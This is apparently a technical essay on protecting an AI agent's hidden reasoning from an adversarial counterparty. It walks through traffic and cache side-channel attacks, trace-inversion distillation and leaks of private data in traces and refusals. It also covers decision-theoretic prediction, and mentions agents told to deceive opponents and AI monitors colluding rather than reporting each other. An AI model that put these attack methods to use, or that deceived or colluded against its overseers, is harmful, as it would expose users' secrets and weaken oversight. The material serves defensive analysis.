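In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much encrypted traffic reveals about a user's question. They asked 28 commercial models 100 variants of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the target topic from the encrypted traffic alone. A classifier scores 100% if it finds every target conversation without a false alarm, and random guessing scores about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models and 71.2% on the least exposed,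 Amazon's Nova Lite.

An eavesdropper looking for a rare topic must raise very few false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or projected that if one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, an eavesdropper could identify a fifth of those conversations on the same 17 models with no false alarms. They extrapolated this from a much smaller test.

They also tried three defences. The figures are for GPT-4o-mini, which benefited less than most models.

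| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | The answer appears in larger steps |
| Insert fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Sending tokens in groups removed most of the risk for most other models. OpenAI and Microsoft have adopted random padding, and McDonald and Bar Or think this probably makes the current attack impractical. A service can get stronger protection by making every packet the same size and sending packets at a constant rate, but this adds delay and a lot of traffic.

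The attack inferred the topic of the prompt, not the content of the reasoning trace. It would probably extend to a trace streamed as readable text, since the leak comes from streaming itself. A trace that stays on the provider's servers produces no streamed packets, so an eavesdropper learns only one thing about it, which is how long the delay was before the answer began.

The connection to the seller is much easier to protect. The firm's go-between sends one of 18 messages, so it can pad all 18 to the same length and send each in a single piece. The padding adds a few bytes, and an eavesdropper then learns nothing from the size.

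### Reply length, shared caches and errors

The total length of an answer can also reveal private information. McDonald and Bar Or describe an earlier attack that inferred the target language of a model's translation from its total response time. This works because the same text takes more tokens in some languages than in others. For a reasoning model, the delay before the answer roughly indicates how long its reasoning trace is.

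Methods that make models faster create further differences in timing. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) describes services in which the main model checks tokens drafted in advance. The model accepts more of these tokens when the text is predictable, so the speed of a reply depends on its content. Services may also cache their work on earlier prompts, so a new prompt that starts the same way gets a faster response.

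Suppose a provider shares one such cache among all its customers, and the firm's prompts always begin "You are buying a licence. Your ceiling is $1,100." A seller who knew the wording could send all 16 versions to the same server, see which reply started soonest, and learn the ceiling without contacting the agent. The provider can close this channel by giving each customer a separate cache, but it then has to repeat computation that a shared cache would avoid.

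Programs that agents write can leak in similar ways. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a loop that contacts a website a number of times set by a secret value. If an agent's program contacted the seller's site once for every $100 of the ceiling, the site's log would show 11 visits. An error that occurs only when an offer exceeds the ceiling reveals one bit per run, and a retry loop like CaMeL's lets an attacker collect more bits.

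Tallam and Miller propose capping loops or combining the requests a loop makes into one. They also propose returning errors as ordinary results, so that success and failure follow the same steps and take the same time. They did not test these fixes, but the buying agent could apply them easily. If anything goes wrong inside the model host, the go-between can send "refuse", which is already on its list.

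### Recovering text from a processor's cache

A spying program on the same machine as the model can learn much more than the length of a reply. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) reconstructed text that a model was writing, without permission to read it.

A model produces each token as a number, which ordinary software converts to text by looking it up in a table. Each lookup uses a particular part of the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. The spying program fills the cache with its own data, waits for a lookup, and measures which of its data have become slow to read. Many tokens leave similar patterns, so the researchers trained a language model to turn the sequence of patterns into plausible text.

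On two sets of ordinary answers, an AI judge found that 57% to 93% of the reconstructions meant the same as the originals, depending on the model, software and computer. On a live agent built with OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents locally, the attack recovered the meaning of 30% of opening passages. The attacker learned the cache patterns from 250 specially designed requests, which took about six minutes.

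Weiss and colleagues reconstructed only answers, but their attack would probably also work on a reasoning trace that the software displays or stores, because the same table converts the trace into text. The assumed attacker could run the spying program, since they may run code on the machine even though they don't control it. In the buying agent's case, the seller's tool could be that program. It would have to run on the same processor core but wouldn't need a capability for the trace.

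Turning off the feature that lets two programs run on one core at once would block this attack, but it would reduce performance by 25% to 35%. Rearranging the table from time to time would make the attack harder, because the attacker would have to learn the patterns again, but it wouldn't stop the leak. A simpler option is for the firm to pay for a second machine and run the seller's tool there, so that the tool and the model share no processor cache.

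### Time protection and its unfinished proof

Programs that take turns on a processor can spy on each other in the same way. When the first program stops, it leaves its data in the cache. Some of the second program's memory is then slow to read, and the slow reads reveal which parts of the cache the first program used.

*Time Protection* (2018), by Qian Ge and colleagues, proposes that operating systems prevent timing leaks between programs as routinely as they stop programs from reading each other's memory. The researchers implemented their design in seL4, the kernel whose security proof excludes hardware timing. Their modified kernel gives each program its own share of the larger caches. Before switching programs, it clears the smaller caches and other records inside the processor core. It then waits until a fixed time to start the next program, so the length of the switch doesn't leak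 information too.

Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that the ordinary x86 and Arm chips Ge tested lacked some of the instructions this requires. They had no way to clear many of the records inside a core, so some channels stayed open whatever the kernel did. Cheshire, a newer platform based on the open RISC-V processor standard, has an instruction that clears everything in the core and waits until a set time.

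Nobody has yet proved that seL4 closes these channels. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, 2023) describes the hardware's behaviour in a form that could connect to the kernel's existing proofs. The next step is to show that the kernel, while serving one program, accesses only memory addresses in that program's partition.

The first attempt added a running list of touched addresses to the kernel's mathematical model. Many older proofs relied on certain steps changing nothing, but the list changed at more than 125 points. As Sison explained in *Where are we with Time Protection?* (2026), the proofs still had more than 685 breakages after some repairs, so the team changed its approach.

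The team must also connect the model to the kernel's C code, a step Liang (2025) worked on in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*. A proof that two programs behave alike doesn't show which addresses they touch, because they can give identical results even if one reads memory outside its partition.

The first planned proofs cover partitions that never communicate. The firm needs proofs that also cover communication, because the trace's partition has to send actions to the go-between. Sison's team has implemented one-way communication designed to have no timing channel in the reverse direction, but still has to verify it.

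Even with a finished proof, clearing caches between turns can't stop leaks between two programs running on the same core at the same time, as in the attack by Weiss and colleagues. The system would have to run them on separate cores.

### How long a reply should wait

The firm can't stop the seller from timing its replies, but it can choose when to send them. Suppose the agent's reasoning takes between 2 and 60 seconds. If the firm sends each reply as soon as it is ready, and the seller measures the delay to the nearest second, there are 59 possible delays. Each delay can carry up to log2 59, or about 5.9, bits of information.

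If the go-between must release each reply exactly 10, 30 or 60 seconds after the seller's message, the delay can reveal at most log2 3 (about 1.58) bits. If it always waits 60 seconds, the delay reveals nothing.

The table compares these rules, assuming every reasoning time from 2 to 60 seconds is equally likely. The last column shows the worst case for the firm, in which one delay sorts the 16 possible ceilings in the way that most helps the seller, who then names a final price.

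| When replies leave | Most that one delay can reveal | Average wait | Most the seller can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as they are ready | 5.9 bits | 31 seconds | $850 |
| At 10, 30 or 60 seconds | 1.58 bits | 43 seconds | $675 |
| At 30 or 60 seconds | 1 bit | 46 seconds | $600 |
| At 60 seconds only | 0 bits | 60 seconds | $450 |

The 10-second release isn't worth keeping. Dropping it adds less than three seconds to the average wait and reduces the seller's best result by $75. Going from two release times to one adds a longer delay, about 14 seconds per reply, but removes the remaining $150.

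A real agent's delays would rarely separate the ceilings so neatly. The limits still matter because they also hold when an attacker has persuaded the model to stall on purpose. But they apply to each reply separately, and three replies with three possible delays each can form 27 patterns, enough to identify one of 16 ceilings. Combined with the 18 possible messages, three release times raise the limit per reply from 4.2 to about 5.75 bits.

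For this to work, the go-between has to time the replies itself, because an attacker may have misled the model. It also needs a fixed reply, such as "refuse", to send when the reasoning runs past 60 seconds. Otherwise, a late reply would reveal that the decision was difficult for the agent.

A minute's wait is tolerable when the agent is buying a licence but not when it is answering a customer's questions in a live chat. The firm could instead stop all reasoning after 20 seconds and send every reply then. The delay would still reveal nothing, but the agent would have less time to consider a complicated offer.

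### Rebuilding reasoning from answers

Answers can also help someone obtain useful reasoning without any access to the trace. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov call their method for this trace inversion, and it has three stages:

1. The attacker collects questions, full reasoning traces and answers from an open model, and shortens the traces into summaries. The attacker then trains an inversion model to write the full trace when given the question, summary and answer.
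2. The attacker sends questions to the target model and runs the inversion model on the answers and summaries it returns.
3. The attacker trains a third model, the student, on the rebuilt traces.

In their test on GPT-5 mini, which showed only summaries and answers, the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives the student's scores on two problem sets, one covering mathematics and the other covering mathematics, physics and chemistry. DeepSeek-R1 is a strong open model, and R1-Distill is a much smaller one.

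| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries | 56.8% | 11.7% |
| Traces rebuilt with help from DeepSeek-R1 | 77.6% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1's own traces | 79.8% | 44.8% |
| Traces rebuilt with help from R1-Distill | 73.2% | 31.6% |
| R1-Distill's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% |

Rebuilt traces raised the student's scores by 21 and 31 percentage points compared with training on answers and summaries. Much of that gain arose because training on answers and summaries made the student worse than it was at the start. An attacker with access to DeepSeek-R1 would have done slightly better by using its traces directly and ignoring GPT-5 mini.

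The results with R1-Distill are better evidence that a hidden model's answers help. The rebuilt traces beat R1-Distill's own by 10 and 12 points, and that advantage came from GPT-5 mini's outputs. But the student ended only 2 and 3 points above its starting scores. Zhang and colleagues expect the method to help more when the target is much stronger than any model the attacker can already read.

Hiding summaries as well reduces the gain. When DeepSeek-R1 was the target and R1-Distill the attacker's open model, removing summaries lowered the student's score from 71.8% to 66.4% on MATH500 and from 36.3% to 29.7% on JEEBench. But users would also lose their only view of how the model reached its answer.

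A rebuilt trace can be useful without resembling the original. Researchers could compare the two for DeepSeek-R1, because its real traces are readable. With summaries and the weaker open model, the rebuilt traces scored 52.8 out of 100 for shared tokens, and some overlap is inevitable between two solutions to the same problem. Lu and colleagues likewise measure how closely an exposed trace matches the model's reasoning separately from how well it trains a student, because training a student well doesn't show that the trace matches.

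The difference matters to the buying firm. A seller could use the negotiation's messages to generate a convincing trace in which the agent mentions a limit of $1,200, but the figure would be a guess. If S is the ceiling, T the transcript of messages and R a trace rebuilt from T, then:

I(S; R) ≤ I(S; T)

The rebuilt trace can't contain more information about the ceiling than the messages do, so trace inversion doesn't break isolation or exceed the limit on what actions reveal.

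A model's general skill at reasoning is harder to protect than the ceiling in a single negotiation, because it stays the same across thousands of conversations. Zhang and colleagues collected 10,000 answers and summaries from GPT-5 mini for $70.13. A company that sells detailed answers can slow this kind of collection by limiting how many questions each customer asks, but it can't withhold the answers, because they are what it sells.

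### Private facts in answers and refusals

An answer can reveal a private fact without stating it. *InferPriv* (2026) tested assistants that knew personal details about a user and wrote routine messages for them. When told to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash never disclosed a protected detail directly. Recipients could still infer one at a rate of 21.0% for GPT-6.1-Sol and 13.0% for Gemini-3.8-Flash, even with only one guess per reply.

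Refusals can be just as revealing. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, gave models invented personal records, told them not to share other people's data, and then asked whether a particular person had a mental health diagnosis. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75% of people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. Most of the remaining people without a diagnosis received a plain "no".

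The model had checked the record before deciding whether to refuse. If half the people asked about had a diagnosis, a refusal would raise the probability that a particular person had one from 50% to 75%. A filter that searches for names and numbers would find nothing to block in the refusal.

Software can prevent this leak by refusing every question of that kind before the model sees the record. It then also refuses people who are entitled to an answer, unless another part of the system checks who is asking.

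### Private data in visible traces

When a service shows the reasoning trace, models are poor at keeping secrets out of it. Otroshi Shahreza found that protected records appeared only in the reasoning in 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model. For Qwen3 8B, turning reasoning on reduced leaks in answers from 55% to 42% of replies. But records appeared in either the answer or the trace in 65% of replies, so anyone who could see both would find leaks more often than with reasoning off. An instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference for any model.

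Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, put invented personal data in a prompt and asked six models for it. On average, the models disclosed the data in 52.3% of trials when asked plainly and in 86.3% when asked to reason step by step. Llama 3.3 gave out social security numbers in 4% of plain trials and in every step-by-step trial. These figures count disclosures in answers as well as in traces, and the prompts asked for the data outright, so the figures don't measure how often a trace would reveal it by accident.

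Other tests found leaks that appear only in traces. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) recorded 629 runs in which a model leaked protected values under attack. In 20.8% of those runs the values appeared only in the trace, and in another 11.4% they appeared in both the trace and the answer. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), GLM-5.1 reached a sensitive conclusion in 89.8% of its traces and 82.7% of its final answers.

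Filters caught some of these leaks, but no filter worked well on every model. Ahrend and colleagues used Claude Opus as a judge to detect personal data in other models' output. The judge scored 0.998 on Llama 3.3 but 0.256 on DeepSeek-R1, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives extra weight to the most sensitive data. A specialised detector of names and numbers had scores that varied less between models, but its lowest was 0.619.

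Keeping the reasoning trace out of the environment is safer than deleting the original record afterwards, because a trace that remains in the conversation can still leak the record. When Otroshi Shahreza removed a record but left earlier reasoning that contained it, Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 later replies.

### Which channels the firm can close

The third premise is largely true for the channels between the buying agent and the seller, but it is weaker where the agent shares hardware or a network with strangers.

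| Channel | What the firm can do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Readable traces and shared logs | Close it by keeping traces on protected machines | Users can't inspect the reasoning |
| Size of messages to the seller | Close it by padding all 18 messages to one length | A few bytes |
| Timing of replies to the seller | Close it with one release time, or limit it with several | An average wait of 60 seconds with one time, or 46 with two |
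| Shared prompt cache | Close it by using a provider with separate caches | Some repeated computation |
| Shared processor | Close it by moving the seller's tool to another machine | A second machine |
| Encrypted traffic to the model provider | Reduce it with padding, or send packets of one size at a constant rate | More traffic, and delay if the rate is constant |
| The agent's choice of message | Limit it with a short list | Fewer kinds of deal |

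Most of these measures depend on the firm's choice of machines and software, so the seller can't undo them by misleading the model. The provider's graphics processors are the main gap, because other customers' jobs may run on them and no comparable proof covers their timing. The firm could rent processors that nobody else uses, but it would then pay for them even when its agent is idle.

These limits also cover only the listed channels. Lampson doubted that every channel could be found, and the surprises during seL4's security proof support his doubt. A designer can calculate that three possible release times reveal at most 1.58 bits per reply, but cannot calculate a limit for a channel that nobody has noticed.

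## Environments that predict an agent without reading it

Even if the firm closes every channel between its agent and the seller, the seller may still know what the agent will do. It only needs to experiment before the negotiation with the agent's model, which it may be able to download or rent. This possibility tests the fourth premise, that an environment cannot exploit reasoning it never receives.

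### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have studied a stylised version of this situation since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem. A player can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already guessed the player's choice. If it expected the player to take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside. Otherwise it left that box empty.

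Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. The choice can't change what is already in the boxes, so that means taking both and gaining an extra $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. That means taking only one box, because people who do so nearly always leave with $1 million.

Suppose the player is an AI agent, and a tester applies the replay test for isolation, which fixes the agent's actions and swaps its reasoning. The predictor filled the box before the agent began to reason, so its contents stay the same whichever trace the tester swaps in, and the environment passes. Yet across many agents, the contents match the agents' reasoning almost perfectly, because each agent's model determines both the prediction and the reasoning. Changing the model would change both, but the replay test doesn't do that.

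### Payoffs that depend on the policy

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the reward depends on the situation and the action. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies problems in which the reward can also depend directly on the policy.

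Their main example is a self-driving car. Suppose a manufacturer compares careful and aggressive driving by having a car pick one at random each morning. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving performs better. The manufacturer then makes all its cars careful. Drivers learn that these cars always give way and start cutting in front of them, so journeys take longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The drivers learn this by reading about the cars or meeting others of the same type, without seeing any car's software.

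Bell and colleagues also give a version of Newcomb's problem with smaller payoffs. Let p be the probability that the agent takes only the opaque box. The predictor knows p and fills the box with probability p. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5, so the expected rewards are:

One box: 10p

Both boxes: 5 + 10p

Average under the policy: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

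For any given p, taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking one. But the agent's average rises with p, from 5 if it always takes both to 10 if it always takes one.

Many learning programs estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly choose the one that looks best. Bell and colleagues proved that if such a program keeps trying every action and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is the best available given that the program follows that policy. Always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy here, so the program ends up with 5 instead of 10. In some other problems, such a program can't settle on any policy.

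### A seller with a copy of the buyer

Suppose the seller has the model and instructions that the firm's agent uses, but not the memo stating its ceiling. The instructions might be a standard template from a software supplier. The seller runs its own copy of the agent 16 times, once with each possible ceiling, and opens at $1,600 each time. The copy always counters at half its ceiling, rounded down to a multiple of $100, with a minimum of $100.

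In the real negotiation, the agent counters at $500. A seller with the copy can tell from this figure that the ceiling is $1,000 or $1,100, so it names a final price of $1,000 and makes the sale. Averaged over all 16 ceilings, and assuming the agent accepts any final price up to its ceiling, this seller earns $800, while a seller without the copy, which can't interpret the counteroffer, earns $450.

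This doesn't exceed the limit on what an agent's actions can reveal. The counteroffer had eight possible values, so it carried at most 3 bits, and the 18 permitted messages allow about 4.2 bits. The seller learned nothing about the ceiling by running the copy beforehand, because it had to guess a ceiling for each run. But it learned how to decode the agent's behaviour, so it could use nearly everything the agent's message revealed.

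Secrets that the model works out for itself are more exposed. Suppose the agent has read only public price lists and concluded that the firm could switch to a cheaper rival product. A copy that reads the same lists will probably reach the same conclusion. The seller can read the copy's reasoning trace freely, so it no longer needs the original trace, which isolation still protects. McLean's key-generating program has the same weakness, because anyone with a copy can generate the key again.

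Predictability can also help the buyer. Suppose the seller names one final price, and the agent follows a rule to refuse anything above $500, even if its ceiling is higher.

| Agent's rule | What the seller expects | Price | Seller earns on average | Buyer gains on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any price up to the ceiling | This rule | $800 | $450 | $225 |
| Refuse anything above $500 | The rule above | $800 | $0 | $0 |
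| Refuse anything above $500 | This rule, after testing a copy | $500 | $375 | $412.50 |

The stubborn agent does well only if it is willing to follow its rule at a loss and the seller knows that it is stubborn. With a ceiling of $1,100 and a final price of $800, the agent would gain $300 by giving in. If the agent decides case by case, it will give in, and so will the seller's copy of it, so the seller will charge $800.

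Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a blackmailer who exploits this kind of weakness. A researcher who has an AI agent's source code can release a computer virus that will cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so an agent that follows causal decision theory pays. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus. An agent that chooses the best policy in advance and keeps to it would refuse, so the researcher would not release the virus.

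The blackmailer needs no access to the running agent, so isolating the agent does not protect it. Soares and Fallenstein propose changing how agents decide, although they had no complete formal theory of how to do so. They also point out that a predictor who is right only 90% of the time can create the same kind of problem.

### Fair problems and isolated environments

Decision theorists call a problem fair if its outcome depends on what an agent does, or would do, and not on how the agent decides. Two agents that would behave identically in every situation must get the same outcome in a fair problem, even if one reasons at length and the other looks up its answers in a table. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor rewards any agent that would take one box, whatever its reasons.

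Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, describes an unfair problem in which "mind police" destroy any agent they judge to be using a particular decision theory. Behaving well doesn't protect an agent, because the police punish it for the theory they think it uses.

Isolation is a different requirement, which concerns only the reasoning of one running agent. It does not restrict how the environment responds to what the agent would have done or to the kind of model the agent runs on. An environment can therefore meet either requirement without meeting the other.

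| | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | A predictor runs a copy of the agent and fills the boxes accordingly | The mind police judge the agent by its published source code |
| Not isolated | A predictor fills the boxes after reading the agent's choice in its trace | The mind police judge the agent by its trace |

The predictor that reads the trace is fair only if the choice in the trace matches the agent's actual choice. If a tester swapped in a trace with the opposite choice, the predictor would fill the boxes differently, so this environment isn't isolated.

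The firm can isolate its agent's reasoning traces by controlling its own software, but it can't make others treat the agent fairly. However the firm handles those traces, a seller might still charge more to any customer whose agent runs on a model the seller believes is gullible.

### The troll under the bridge

An agent can do worse because of how it reasons, even when nobody inspects or copies its reasoning. *Troll Bridge*, a post by Abram Demski about results he credits to Sam Eisenstat, gives an example. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if it arrives safely, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses and its logic is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

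The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. PA would be inconsistent if a contradiction followed from its axioms. The agent searches for proofs in PA of what each action would lead to and takes the action with the best proven result. If the search doesn't favour either action, the agent stays off the bridge.

The agent becomes certain that crossing the bridge would be a disaster. But the bridge is safe if PA is consistent, and most people who have considered the question think PA is. PA can't prove its own consistency, but that would seem to justify only uncertainty about crossing.

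By Löb's theorem, if PA proves "if S is provable, then S is true", then PA proves S. The argument applies this with S as the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose PA proves S.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing brings 10 or 0. PA has then proved two different results of crossing, which means it has also proved that the agent does not cross.
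4. But PA can check the agent's successful search and prove that the agent does cross. PA has therefore proved a contradiction.
5. This meets the troll's condition, so the bridge blows up and the agent gets −10.
6. So, if PA proves S, then crossing does bring −10, which means S is true.
7. PA can carry out steps 1 to 6 itself. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves S.

The agent finds this proof, along with a simple proof that the stream brings 0, and chooses the stream.

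The post makes the first two assumptions in the opposite order. A commenter objected that Löb's theorem doesn't generally work inside another assumption, which in this case is that the agent crosses. The order above avoids this problem, and the post uses that order in a later version of the argument.

This troll doesn't need access to the agent's memory. It sees whether the agent crosses and checks a fact about arithmetic that is the same for everyone. If a tester replaced the agent's reasoning but the agent still crossed, the troll would respond the same way. The environment is therefore isolated, but the agent still misses out on 10.

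### Trolls that check the agent's motives

In a second version, the agent weighs probabilities instead of relying only on proofs. It also follows a "chicken rule" that makes it cross if it is certain that it won't. The rule prevents the agent from ruling out an action before considering its consequences. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule.

A similar proof convinces the agent that crossing would lead to an explosion. It stays off the bridge even if an explosion would lose it only 0.000001 and a safe crossing would gain it 10. Demski considers this a clearer mistake than the first, because an agent that weighs probabilities should be able to take such a small risk.

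This troll has to know why the agent crossed, so isolation would help. An isolated troll would have to treat every crossing the same way, and the proof would fail at the step where the chicken rule triggers the explosion. But this would work only if the agent knew that the troll was isolated. The troll also must not have a copy of the agent, because it could use the copy to work out beforehand whether the chicken rule would apply.

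Several commenters thought the first agent was reasoning sensibly. It acts only on proof and can't prove that its logic is consistent, so it has good reason to avoid a bridge that is safe only if its logic is consistent. Demski accepts the decision but not the reasoning, because the agent is certain that the bridge would blow up when it should be uncertain, and it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

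Another commenter pointed out that the first proof depends on what the agent does by default. If it crosses whenever its search is inconclusive, step 3 fails. Demski replied that the troll could also blow up the bridge whenever the agent acts by default. But the troll would then have to know which line of the agent's program had run, and isolation would prevent it from finding out by inspection. The reply therefore works only if the troll can read or copy the agent.

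Casper discusses a possible repair. The agent could keep its ordinary estimate of the outcome of crossing, even when it imagines having proved that crossing is bad. In that imagined case, it could cross because it expected to benefit. Crossing would then no longer imply a fault in its logic, so the proof would fail. However, the agent's expectations about imagined actions would no longer always follow from what it can prove.

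The practical danger is small. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent doesn't search for proofs about itself, so if it starts out expecting the bridge to be safe, it crosses. Demski says in the comments that such scenarios are not high on his list of concerns. Still, the example shows that isolation can't protect an agent from a flaw in its own reasoning.

### Cooperation between readable programs

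Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version used in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 0.

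FairBot, a program that Bárász and colleagues studied in 2014, reads its opponent's source code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need the other to cooperate first. Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If S is provable, each FairBot will find a proof and cooperate, so S is true. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable, so both FairBots cooperate.

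An opponent can't exploit FairBot by defecting, because FairBot would find no proof of cooperation and would defect too. So two FairBots are in a program equilibrium, which means neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept of program equilibrium in 2004.

This cooperation depends on whether each player can detect changes in the other's program. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other player observes, the only stable outcomes without randomisation are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

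They also measured how much information cooperation requires, using eight short programs rather than language models. At a transparency of 0, a program received no information about which opponent it faced, and at 1 it could identify the opponent exactly. Each program also had a caution level. At 0.8, it cooperated only if it assigned a probability of at least 80% to facing an opponent with which it would cooperate.

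At that level, when programs learned about each other's behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was only 0.14, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency. These thresholds depend on an assumption about two pairings whose outcomes are unproved. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but not from a single threshold upwards.

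Both sides of the licence sale would also gain if the seller could read the ceiling and had committed itself to charging 60% of it. Every sale would go through. The seller would expect $510, instead of the $450 it expects when it charges $800 without knowing the ceiling, and the buyer would expect $340 instead of $225.

This deal requires the buyer to verify the seller's commitment and the seller to verify the buyer's ceiling. Under isolation, the seller has only the buyer's word, and a buyer with a ceiling of $1,100 could claim it was $500 and pay $300. Isolation protects the buyer from a seller that would exploit its ceiling, but it also prevents the buyer from showing its reasoning to a seller that had committed to a fair price.

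The loss of cooperation can be an advantage for safety methods that rely on AI agents to check one another's work. Duclaux and colleagues use mutual cooperation to represent agents that collude instead of reporting each other. In that setting, their results are a reason to limit what the agents can learn about one another.

### Language models that exchange programs

An isolated agent can still choose to publish a program that will act for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could use such programs. They first gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time with comments and strategy names removed, and 84.2%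 of the time with every name in the code scrambled. Newer models are much better at programming, so they would probably score higher.

The researchers then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each agent first described its strategy in plain language, which its opponent never saw, and then wrote the program. Over ten rounds, it could study its opponent's previous program and revise its own. The agents' plans were private and their code was public, much as in isolation with voluntary disclosure.

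Some agents were told to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents often wrote programs meant to mislead their opponents, but didn't score much better than them. In a simulation where successful types became more common, populations in the prisoner's dilemma could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over.

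Publishing code can therefore support cooperation between language models but doesn't ensure it. Publishing also gives a predictor an exact copy of the program that will act. If the buying agent published a program that accepted any price up to $1,100, the seller could read that limit in the code.

### Randomness, private inputs and secret weights

An agent can make itself harder to predict by choosing at random. Casper describes a game in which a predictor puts a $1 loss in the box it expects the agent to choose and a $3 prize in the other. An agent that the predictor can always anticipate loses $1 every round. If the agent instead chooses by a coin flip whose outcome the predictor can't foresee, it wins $1 per round on average.

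Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but a computer often generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. A predictor with the model, its inputs and the seed can reproduce every choice. The agent should therefore draw its random numbers from a physical source that the predictor can't observe.

Even then, a predictor can learn the odds of each choice by running a copy of the agent many times. With 1,000 runs, a seller could estimate the probability of any particular reply to within about 3 percentage points. Randomness therefore helps when an agent would lose if a single choice were predicted, but not when the environment responds to the agent's odds. In the version of Newcomb's problem with smaller payoffs, an agent that flips a coin averages 7.5, compared with 10 for one that always takes one box.

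Agents may also fail to learn the right odds. Bell and colleagues studied a problem in which Death predicts a traveller's policy and waits in the city where it expects the traveller to be. The best policy is to choose each of the two cities with equal probability. A common kind of learning program, which usually picks the option it currently rates highest but occasionally experiments, can't settle on this policy. In a variant with unequal odds, a program that varied its choices more smoothly learned the best policy, as long as it reduced its randomness slowly enough.

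Randomness is a poor way for the buying agent to hide its ceiling. A random opening counteroffer would reveal nothing about the ceiling, but it might exceed it. Always opening at $100 would reveal just as little without that risk. A seller with a copy of the agent would learn this habit, but the habit wouldn't reveal the ceiling because it is the same for every ceiling.

Private inputs are more useful. If the firm never discloses the memo, the seller can't learn the ceiling from its copy, although it can try all 16 possibilities. If the firm also gives its agent a secret instruction about how to open, the seller has to consider every combination of instruction and ceiling, and a $500 counteroffer no longer narrows the ceiling to two possibilities. But a private input prevents prediction only if it changes the agent's behaviour and the seller can't guess it. The firm also shouldn't hide everything.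 If its agent refuses any price above $500, the seller has to know this, or both sides end up with nothing.

Keeping the model's weights (its trained parameters) secret gives the firm limited protection, because a seller only needs to know how the model behaves. The seller can't download a commercial model such as Claude, but it can rent access and run the same 16 test negotiations. A model that the firm had trained further on private data would be harder to imitate, and the firm could refuse to let outsiders query it.

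If someone steals a model's weights, updating the model may not stop the thief from predicting its behavior. Soares and Fallenstein consider a blackmailer who steals an agent's original source code before the agent can modify itself. The blackmailer can still use the old code to predict how the agent will modify itself and what it will do afterwards. An update reliably defeats such prediction only if it depends on something the thief doesn't have, such as new private data.

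The seller can also learn the agent's habits from earlier deals, as drivers learned to cut in front of careful cars. If many firms use the same model with similar instructions, the seller can learn from its deals with all of them. The buying agent should therefore negotiate in a way that would protect the firm even if the seller knew its full policy. It could open at the same price whatever its ceiling is, give the same answer to every question about its budget, and keep to a limit it is willing to let the seller discover.

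## Proofs, certificates and test results as information for an adversary

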